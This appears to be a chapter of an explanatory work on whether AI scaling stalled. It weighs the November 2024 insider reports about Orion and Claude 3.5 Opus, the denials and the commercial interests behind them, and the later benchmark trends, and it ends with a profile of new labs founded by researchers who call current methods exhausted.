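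## Insider remarks on the end of pretraining and the reports of a plateau

Rumours about unreleased models can mislead the public as easily as they can mislead a competitor. In November 2024, three news organisations reported within five days that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the people building them. Most of the evidence concerned pretraining, but by the end of the month some writers were claiming that AI as a whole had stalled.

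### Three reports in five days

The Information's article of 9 November, "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows", was about Orion, a large model OpenAI had been training. In May, Sam Altman had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. According to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, employees who tried it said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One employee said it might be no better than earlier models at programming.

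The article also covered OpenAI's response. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* quotes a passage explaining that the industry was working harder to improve models after their initial training, "potentially yielding a different type of scaling law".

Two days later, Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported for Reuters that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had "plateaued". Sutskever, an early champion of scaling, had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had since founded his own company. "Plateaued" appears only in the reporters' paraphrase. In the direct quotes, he called the 2010s "the age of scaling", said everyone was now looking for the next thing, and added, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." He evidently still believed in scaling, but wanted companies to scale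 something else.

Most of the Reuters article covered what companies were trying instead. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had told a conference that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow test, but the example shows why insiders could doubt pretraining without expecting AI to stall.

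NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a copy of Bloomberg's 13 November article, extended the story to three companies. Two people said Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes and, as of late summer, had trouble with programming questions it hadn't been trained on. Three said the next version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations. At Anthropic, one person said, Claude 3.5 Opus did better on tests than the older Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was still post-training Orion and that there was "plenty of potential to make these models better".

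### How big an improvement should insiders have expected?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's errors to the resources used to train it. OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, published the best-known version in 2020. They found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, was proportional to computing power raised to the −0.05. Each successive 11% reduction in loss therefore required ten times as much computing power (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Returns had been diminishing from the start, so a report of "diminishing returns" did not by itself mean that the law had failed.

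Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) relays the detail that Orion matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, and concludes that the other 80% would probably add little. A rough calculation shows what the scaling laws would have predicted. Finishing the run meant five times as much training as it had taken to match GPT-4. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, put the increase in computing power from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about a hundredfold. If each multiplication of computing power by the same factor brings the same gain in ability, a fivefold increase should bring

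log 5 / log 100 = 0.35

of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion should then have been about a third of a generation ahead of GPT-4, even with the scaling laws working perfectly. Employees who expected another leap like the one to GPT-4 would have been disappointed anyway.

Sevilla thought this had happened. In *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, a TIME article by Booth (2024), he said that people he had talked to at OpenAI and Anthropic had extremely high expectations, including that AI would already be able to write a PhD thesis. He also noted that GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3, and that only 19 months had passed since GPT-4. A model a hundred times bigger than GPT-4 might need a million chips, more than any known cluster had.

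The report about Claude 3.5 Opus is better evidence of a problem, because Bloomberg's source compared the model's performance with what was expected for its size. Anthropic told Booth that it had seen no "signs of deviations from scaling laws". Both statements could be true, because scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, and a model can meet that forecast without improving much on the tests that matter to customers.

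### From one stage of training to "AI has hit a wall"

Gary Marcus had argued in a March 2022 essay that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was hitting a wall. Altman, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun had all mocked or disputed the essay, so the phrase "hitting a wall" was already famous when the first signs of trouble appeared.

The Information limited its claim to the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. On the same day, TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) summarized the claim as "the rate of improvement seems to be slowing down". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* said that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling" and extended the slowdown to the entire industry.

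Marcus announced in *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached diminishing returns. His new evidence was a podcast remark by the investor Marc Andreessen, who said adding chips was no longer making models more intelligent, and a social media post about Orion by The Information's editor. The post only repeated what the editor's own publication had reported, so it did not confirm anything.

News reports broadened Sutskever's remark in the same way. Hu and Tong had written that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The next day The Obsolete Newsletter called this an acknowledgement "that scaling has plateaued", which would also cover the reasoning methods behind o1. The same article later distinguished pretraining from those methods and described o1 as a possible way forward. PC Gamer's headline, *Open AI co-founder reckons AI training has hit a wall*, applied the remark to all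 training, although the text described pretraining correctly. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery* ended with "as LLM scaling hits a wall".

Some writers changed the facts as well as the scope. Futurism wrote that Sutskever was describing OpenAI's own recent tests. Hu and Tong report no such statement, and he had left OpenAI in May, so Futurism's claim made an outsider's opinion look like a leak. BTW Media's *AI leaders explore new ways to boost intelligence* still called him OpenAI's chief scientist and said he had complained about "the current AI architecture", which means the design of the models rather than one stage of their training.

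After Bloomberg's article, Siegler wrote in *The AI Wall* that OpenAI's competitors all seemed to be "hitting the same wall, all at once", though his subtitle suggested that the plateau was probably temporary. By 26 November, *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024), written for Georgetown University's law school, pointed to mounting evidence that the era of exponential AI growth might be ending.

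Headlines could suggest a plateau without anyone inventing one, because an accurate headline would have had to explain what pretraining is, whereas everyone knows what a wall is. In several cases, the text was much more careful than the headline. Platformer's headline announced a "scaling wall", but the article warned that the reports were easy to misread and that the development of more powerful systems "continues to accelerate". CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* was accurate in both its headline and its text, which explained that pretraining is only one part of making a model.

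At a Microsoft conference in November, chief executive Satya Nadella said there was a lot of debate about whether the industry had "hit the wall with scaling laws". Marcus treated this as a sign that the establishment was beginning to accept his view, and New Savanna's *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* (2024) agreed. But Nadella was describing a debate that the press reports had helped to start, and he also said that a new scaling law was emerging from using more computing power when a model answers.

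News coverage similarly simplified a remark that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made in December. He told a New York Times conference that progress would "get harder" in 2025 because the low-hanging fruit was gone. NBC New York (2024) carried a CNBC article whose headline described AI development as "finally slowing down". MediaPost's *Google, OpenAI Chiefs Tout AI Innovations Next Year, Albeit More Difficult* also reported that he expected a slowdown, but included his prediction that the industry would make a lot of progress in 2025, especially in reasoning. Progress can get harder without slowing if companies put more money and people into it.

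### Why the remark persuaded people and the denials did not

When Sutskever said in November 2024 that scaling up pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains, he was running a new company with less money and computing power than its rivals. This gave him an interest in the claim, so his remark was weak evidence, like that of the researcher with a new venture in the earlier Bayes example. The remark can seem to go against his interest because, as Hu and Tong wrote when introducing him, he is widely credited with showing how much scaling could achieve. Booth and The Obsolete Newsletter both pointed out his interest in the claim at the time, but many shorter accounts left it out.

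The anonymous employees may have been better witnesses, because leaking that OpenAI's next model is disappointing usually goes against the interest of employees who own its shares. But some leakers have grudges, and readers couldn't tell whether these did, or how many people had spoken. The two people who described Orion to Bloomberg may have been among the employees who had already talked to The Information. If so, Bloomberg's article added little to the evidence about OpenAI. Platformer wrote that Bloomberg had "confirmed" the earlier report.

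The reporters also used different baselines. The Information's sources compared Orion's improvement with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Bloomberg's compared it with the smaller step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Bloomberg's qualifiers, such as "so far" and "as of late summer", were important because OpenAI was still working on the model, but summaries usually left them out.

On 14 November Altman posted "there is no wall", which O'Toole proposed as a quotation of the year (*AI Quotation of the Year*, 2024). Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) noted that OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion a month earlier. He would have had reason to post this whether or not it was true, so it deserved little weight. It was also unclear what he was denying. Platformer thought he might accept the individual reports about Orion and reject only their implications. OpenAI had declined to comment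 on the reports. A sentence about how Orion compared with GPT-4 would have been far more informative than Altman's post.

Others who denied the slowdown had similar interests. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, asked "what wall?", according to the Marketing AI Institute. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sold the chips used for scaling. The Economist's *Nvidia's boss dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* (2024) describes how an in-joke had become a serious question for business. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said there was no evidence that the scaling laws had begun to stop, but that they eventually would, Windows Central reports.

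Amodei gave the most useful answer, in a podcast released on the day of the Reuters report. He said he would bet on scaling continuing but was "not certain of that", and named a shortage of data as one thing that could derail it. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars, so this admission was partly against his interest. Platformer argued that another reason to believe the company was that many of its staff worried about AI and might have been relieved by a slowdown.

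The reports and the denials were often compatible, because the reports concerned pretraining and most of the denials concerned AI progress in general. In December, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the reports were true in "a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said they were false in a larger sense, because companies could now also scale the computing power they used after training.

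No poll or study of press coverage seems to have measured how much the reports changed what the public, investors or officials believed. A survey of the same people's views on AI progress before and after 9 November would have helped, as would a count of how many articles mentioned pretraining in the headline, in the text or not at all. The examples above show that the wording changed, but not how many readers it misled.

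False beliefs about a plateau could have had practical consequences. Booth suggested that a perceived slowdown might push AI safety off the political agenda. He also noted that American export controls and reporting rules assumed that better models would need ever more computing power. If companies could improve models by other means, rules based on the size of a training run would miss some of the progress.

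### "We have but one internet"

Sutskever made his argument in public on 13 December at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where he accepted an award for a 2014 paper he wrote with Vinyals and Quoc Le. Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024) quotes his main claim, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He explained that computing power keeps growing through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached peak data.

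Data matters because a larger model needs more of it. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers get the best results by increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to the size multiplied by the amount of data. A developer with 100 times as much computing power should therefore use a model 10 times larger and 10 times as much data. If it has already used most of the good text on the internet, it can't find 10 times as much. It can still build a larger model, but it will get less for its money than the earlier trend suggested.

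In the transcript *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever says that the existing data can still take the field quite far, so this argument does not imply that pretraining had already stopped working. He gave no date for the end of pretraining. A June 2024 research paper cited by The Digital Insider estimated that companies would exhaust public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The data limit is also less rigid than a fuel reserve, since a developer can train on the same text several times, add images and video, or buy private material.

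Sutskever then said people were turning to agents, synthetic data (text and other material produced by computers) and more computing power at answer time, with o1 as the clearest example of the last. He called working out what synthetic data should mean "a big challenge" but thought all three were worth pursuing. He also showed a graph of brain size against body size in mammals, on which human ancestors and their relatives follow a steeper line than other mammals. He took this as a precedent for finding a different way to scale. He said pretraining was just the first thing the field had worked out how to scale.

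He ended by saying that the field was "obviously" heading toward superintelligence. He said future systems would reason, act as real agents, learn from limited data and be self-aware, but he declined to say how or when. The talk as a whole was not a forecast that AI would stall, though a listener might reasonably think these predictions too confident.

Press accounts of the talk were generally more faithful than accounts of his November remark. Reuters led with his prediction that reasoning would make AI less predictable. The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built* included his point that existing data could still improve models. Even McKay's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, whose headline stressed the ending, listed the reasoning systems Sutskever expected to follow. A recording of the talk was available, whereas the public had only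 one paraphrase and a few quotations from the November interview.

### The verdict on GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus argued that the absence of GPT-5 was the clearest evidence for his case, since OpenAI had every reason to release a model under that name if it had one that was good enough. He added that the end of pure scaling was not the end of AI. He had been less careful in November, when he told Booth that "it seems like we are stuck".

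OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation. Altman had raised expectations further by posting a picture of the Death Star from Star Wars the evening before, and at the launch he compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a PhD. On the first day, the software that chose between the model's faster and slower versions broke down, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some charts in the launch presentation had bars of the wrong height. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, which it soon restored for paying customers.

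These failures were embarrassing but were poor evidence about the limits of AI. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". That month in The New Yorker, in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport asked whether the technology was near its limit. He quoted Sutskever's remark to Reuters about the age of scaling, so a comment made about pretraining nine months earlier became part of the explanation for a disappointing product launch.

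GPT-5 was a bad test of that comment. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on post-training. If so, GPT-5 could not show whether a much larger pretraining run would have helped.

OpenAI's earlier releases also made GPT-5 look less impressive. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, the best model's score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 to 150 with GPT-5. But o1 had already reached 142.3 in December 2024, so customers had had about two-thirds of the improvement for eight months. Most reviewers regularly used the newest models, so they would have noticed a much smaller change than someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

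### Did pretraining slow down?

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was disappointed with its pretraining. Several employees said so in 2024, and the quick withdrawal of GPT-4.5 fits their account. Brown later recalled in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that many OpenAI researchers had turned to reasoning to get more out of limited data. His account is believable because it describes a problem at his own company, though by then he could also describe the solution.

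The evidence about Anthropic is contradictory. The company never released Claude 3.5 Opus, which fits Bloomberg's report. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis, in an essay excerpted in OODA Loop's *Scaling Laws*, criticised journalists for relying on vague leaks. It claimed that the model had performed well and that Anthropic had used it privately to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like the leaks, this claim could not be verified, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contradicted it a month later, writing that no larger model had played any part in training Sonnet.

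Google supplied the strongest evidence against a general limit. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Vinyals attributed the model's performance to improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He said the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". He was promoting a product and had denied for a year that there was a wall. But Gemini 3's benchmark results and Altman's private praise for Google lend his claim some support.

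High benchmark scores do not show which stage of training produced them. To settle the question, a developer would have to publish the loss and computing power of its pretraining runs over several generations, or let outsiders test its models before post-training. The leading American companies rarely do either. The available evidence suggests that in 2024, larger pretraining runs at OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic, improved models less than the companies had expected. The claim that the whole field had reached a limit was never well supported, and Google's results make it less likely.

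### Did AI progress slow down?

The earliest evidence against a plateau came from reasoning models. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition on its first try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Booth notes that OpenAI's staff reportedly called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that the two had a similar base model. If so, most of the gain came from later training and longer reasoning. However, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on some other benchmarks.

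A week after Sutskever's talk, OpenAI demonstrated o3. Even the weaker version that customers later received scored about 10% on FrontierMath, at least five times the score of earlier models.

The longer trend supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 came out 21 months before the full release of o1, and GPT-6 Astra 21 months after. The top score on Epoch's index rose by 16.5 points in the first period, from 125.8 to 142.3, and by about 25 in the second, to 167. Progress was therefore about 50% faster after the reports of a plateau than before them. Epoch dates the acceleration to around April 2024, before any of the November articles, and has found a fairly steady pace of about 14 or 15 points a year since then.

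METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so the horizon more than tripled in the six months after GPT-5's supposedly disappointing launch.

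These figures have wide margins of error, and METR lowered recent models' values by up to 20% when it corrected its method in March 2026. This is far too small a change to turn an increase from minutes to hours into a plateau. A bigger problem is that METR has too few long tasks. It put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and considers any measurement above that unreliable with its current tasks. Its horizons are therefore good evidence against a plateau in 2025 and early 2026, but Epoch's index is the better guide to whether progress sped up or slowed down later in 2026, which METR's horizons can't show.

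Overall AI progress did not slow down after November 2024, at least in the abilities that Epoch and METR measure. Most of those abilities involve tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. A person who mainly used AI to write essays or talk through problems may have seen much less improvement, and a plateau in prose quality would hardly affect either measure.

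## Founders of new labs who call the current approach exhausted

AI kept improving after 2024, but several well-known researchers still think today's methods will never produce human-level intelligence. Some have left large developers to try other methods. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 labs founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

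### Why a new lab needs a different approach

A new lab can't match what the leaders spend on computing power. All 29 labs together raised $23 billion, about a nineteenth of the $441 billion that Anthropic alone must pay under its computing contracts. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion, less than one month of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX.

With the same methods, less computing power means a worse model. Under the 2020 scaling law, a lab with a hundredth of a competitor's computing power would train a model with 26% higher loss (100^0.05 ≈ 1.26). An investor who believes this has little reason to back the smaller lab, however talented its staff. The smaller lab's founder has a much better case if computing power no longer determines who builds the best model.

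Investors can fund a lab without finding that case convincing. AMI Labs was worth about $4.5 billion after its first round. If success would make it worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price, and failure would make it worthless, investors would break even with a 0.3% chance of success. Later share sales would dilute their stake and raise that figure, but an investor could still sensibly back a lab they expected to fail. The money a lab raises is therefore weak evidence that its backers think the founder is right.

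Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Ineffable Intelligence, and it profits when such labs need its chips. It may know more about SSI than most investors do, since Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research.

Earlier founders did not need to argue that scaling was over. Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2020 scaling paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 to train large language models with more attention to safety. Arthur Mensch, who had co-written DeepMind's 2022 research on how to scale models efficiently, started Mistral a year later to build conventional models. Catching up with the leaders was much cheaper then, so the change in founders' arguments could have a commercial motive. But the technical evidence also changed as developers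 began to run short of new text.

### The bets

SSI, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised more money than the other new labs described here. The Economist put its total at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) describes AMI Labs. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* covers Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of David Silver, who led development of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* also mentions Core Automation, started by Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models. The table includes Mistral as a contrast.

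| Lab | Founder and date | Money raised | Technical bet | Claim about current methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and two others, June 2024 | $7–8 billion | Mostly secret; models that learn as reliably as people | They "will go some distance and then peter out" |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, launched March 2026 | $1.03 billion | World models, which predict how a physical situation will develop | Language models "can't truly reason or plan, because they lack a model of the world" |
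| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, launched 2026 | $1.1 billion | Reinforcement learning by agents in simulated environments | Human data is "a kind of fossil fuel" |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, 2026 | – | Models that go on learning while people use them | They lack continuous learning, one of the last critical pieces |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch and two others, 2023 | €105 million (first round) | Conventional language models | No claim that they are exhausted |

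These founders agree that current methods have limits but disagree on what should replace them. LeCun wants AI to learn mainly by observing the world. In a 2016 talk, he compared intelligence to a cake on which reinforcement learning, Silver's method, was only the cherry. Their approaches do overlap, since Silver's agents would also use internal world models to predict the results of their actions.

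### Sutskever's interview with Dwarkesh Patel

Sutskever explained his view in November 2025, in the podcast interview Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when they mostly enlarged one recipe, pretraining. Companies saw the recipe as a low-risk investment because more data and computing power reliably produced a better model, whereas researchers might find nothing. But the data is finite, and the computers are already very large. He said a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything. He concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

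He then argued that research needs less computing power than people think. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he helped create, used two graphics chips. The first experiments with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips from 2017, which he said were equivalent to about two modern ones. SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Its competitors had raised far more but had to spend much of it on serving customers, sales staff and product features, so the gap in research money was smaller than it looked.

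Patel replied that OpenAI was estimated to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. SSI's $3 billion, spread over three years and spent entirely on experiments, would be at most a fifth as much per year. Sutskever answered that larger companies divide their budgets among many projects. He has a point, because SSI could still outspend OpenAI on a single project if OpenAI split its budget evenly among more than six projects.

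Patel also pointed out that the transformer did not take over the field until people had tested it with increasing computing power. He asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever said SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and everyone else, but did not explain how it would choose. His examples are also all successes. Ideas that looked good in small experiments but failed in large ones are mostly forgotten, so his examples show that a small experiment can contain a breakthrough, but not how easily a small lab can recognise one.

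Sutskever expected existing methods to keep improving without ever learning as people do. He thought that Google might have found a way to get more out of pretraining, and that companies could earn "stupendous revenue" even after their progress stalled. He said SSI had promising ideas and was investigating whether they were right, and he guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. When Patel asked how to build one, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

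Three days after his interview with Patel came out, Sutskever posted that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, although "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes this as walking back his comments. He had already told Patel most of this, but he had also talked about progress "stalling out", which the post contradicts. The post deserves more weight than his earlier prediction of a stall, because his company, SSI, would look more valuable if its competitors were about to stall.

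When Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, SSI announced that it would have ten times as much computing power within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," it wrote (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This is consistent with the interview, in which Sutskever accepted that more computing power helps a company build the best system. But it also points to a weakness in the argument to investors, because if SSI's method works, companies with far more chips will try to copy it. Sutskever told Patel that a success would show competitors that something different was possible, and they would then try to work out how.

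Ineffable Intelligence is buying large amounts of computing power too. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that this "anti-LLM" developer will use the same new generation of Nvidia chips as SSI. These labs are betting on scaling a different method.

### Did the belief or the company come first?

A founder may doubt the current approach because he has a company to promote, or he may have started the company because of his doubts. Founders as a group may also seem so sceptical because sceptics are more likely to leave established labs and attract funding. Statements that founders made before starting their companies help distinguish these explanations.

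LeCun's doubts clearly predate his company. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he published in June 2022, more than three years before he left Meta, argued that making models larger was not enough and proposed the architecture his company now uses. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* also dates the architecture to 2022. In May 2024, while Meta was promoting its Llama models, he publicly advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on large language models. That was awkward for Meta, although his research group there would have benefited if the company had shifted spending from language models to alternatives.

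Silver's record is just as long. In 2017 his team at DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In April 2025, months before he left Google, Silver and Richard Sutton predicted in a paper on the "Era of Experience" that learning from experience would eventually far outpace learning from human data. Silver had also played a central role in building Google's Gemini language models. Ravi Mhatre, one of Ineffable's investors, told City AM that Silver's career was "a single, coherent argument" for AI without human knowledge built in. Mhatre had money at stake, but Silver's publications support that description.

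Sutskever is the hardest case to judge. In 2014 he ended a conference talk by saying that success was guaranteed if you trained a very big neural network on a large dataset, and he later helped create GPT-3. In March 2023, while still at OpenAI, he told Patel that data would run out at some point but that there was plenty left. So he saw the limit before he had SSI to promote, but he did not yet think it was close. He made his stronger statements after founding SSI.

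Starting his own company may have changed Ilya Sutskever's view of the current approach, or new evidence may have, since reports that larger pretraining runs were disappointing developers appeared in the same period. He also left OpenAI after a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, so he may have had reasons besides a technical disagreement for starting a new company. By early 2025, when he was raising money, he was telling associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

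His later conduct suggests that he believes it now. He told Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and that he refused. A founder who secretly doubted his method would have been more tempted to sell. His co-founder Daniel Gross, who knew SSI's research, did leave for Meta, which counts slightly against SSI, though Gross may simply have preferred to get money sooner.

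Founders' accounts of why they left are weaker evidence than statements they made at the time, since people can rearrange their memories to fit a later decision. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end. That fits the view that founders doubt the current approach before they decide to leave, but AP reported it after he had changed direction.

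Selection probably explains much of the agreement among founders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of senior researchers at large developers doubt the current approach, and that doubters are ten times as likely as their colleagues to leave and get funding. Doubters would then start

(10 × 0.2) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 71%

of the new labs, although most of the people who know the methods best would disagree with them. Each founder could be entirely sincere, and a journalist who interviewed only founders would still get the wrong impression of opinion in the field.

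Doubts about scaling are also common outside the new labs. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The founders' opinion is therefore fairly ordinary and needs no special explanation. However, many respondents were academics who, like the founders, have less computing power than the leading labs and would benefit if ideas mattered more.

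### The technical case, and what current models can do

Sutskever mainly argues that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. He also suspects that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on tests and then make basic mistakes. In one of his examples, a model fixes a programming bug by adding a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

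Sutskever thinks part of the problem is how models learn from long tasks. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake. This internal sense of how well things are going is called a value function. Sutskever said a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because people have a very reliable value function. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem.

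LeCun argues that text contains little of the information a robot would need to predict the results of its actions in the physical world. His method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a simplified description of what will happen next and ignores irrelevant detail. A self-driving car, for example, needs to know where a bouncing ball is going but not the ball's exact texture. A robot using JEPA could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

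Silver argues that a system trained on human knowledge inherits the limits of that knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for this in Go, where a computer can play millions of games under exact rules. Medicine and economics have no such rules, and an agent trained in a slightly inaccurate simulation of either will learn the wrong lessons.

The broadest of these claims, that language models can't truly reason, is hard to reconcile with recent results. Systems built on these models have produced proofs of famous mathematical problems. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten its computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. LeCun can reply that he means something else by reasoning, but then he needs to name a test that current models fail.

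He has been wrong before about a specific test. In a January 2022 podcast, he said no amount of text would teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. But a correct answer does not show that a model could control a robot, and mathematical proofs are little evidence of that either.

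The evidence on generalisation is mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, whereas the best models had scored below 1% six months earlier. That is serious evidence against Sutskever's view, but people can solve all of the games. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but has become less useful in many ways, which sounds much like the unevenness Sutskever described. That is one reviewer's opinion, and a later version may fix the problem.

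Silver's case partly describes what the leading developers already do. They have relied heavily on reinforcement learning since 2024, and Sutskever had heard that they were using more computing power for it than for pretraining. Their success supports Silver's belief in learning by trial and error, but it also weakens the case for leaving out human text, since they still start by training on it.

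OpenAI supplied part of the missing evidence about pretraining in November 2026, when it showed how the perplexity of its base models, a figure calculated from their loss, had improved over time. To judge whether similar gains now take more computing power, outsiders would also need to know how much each model used.

### What would count for or against each bet

Sutskever could support his claim by letting outsiders teach SSI's model an unfamiliar job. If it learned from a tenth of the examples that the leading developers' models needed, this would show that better generalisation is possible. If an established developer achieved this first by improving its current models, his prediction would have failed. Because his forecast spans 5 to 20 years, the lack of a result so far is almost no evidence against him, and investors might not find out until 2045 if he is wrong.

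The public has seen almost nothing of SSI's research. In late August 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had received access to the most important model release of the year. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) explains that people guessed he meant SSI because his firm had invested in it and another investor had said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Casado named no company, and no release seems to have followed. If SSI does release a language model, as Globes expected, its method may add to the current approach rather than replace it.

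A fair test of AMI Labs would compare its system with a robot controlled by a language model, with both trained on the same amount of data and given tasks in unfamiliar places. LeCun's claim would gain support if his system planned better and lose support if the two did equally well. Researchers close to LeCun published early results in May 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the results supported the goal of JEPA but that current models were still brittle. Alexandre LeBrun, the company's chief executive, told investors not to expect a product within three months or revenue within six. He also predicted that every company would soon call itself a "world model" company to raise money, which would make the label poor evidence of what a company is building.

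Ineffable Intelligence would have strong evidence for its approach if an agent that had learned without human text discovered something useful outside games, and outsiders confirmed it. Success in another game with exact rules would add little to what AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017. If agents that started from human text did better with the same computing power, that would count against Silver's view. The company's news in 2026 was mostly about money, chips and staff. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that in September it hired six people whom it called co-founders, and that it was still valued at about $5 billion.

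## Laws against false claims about AI

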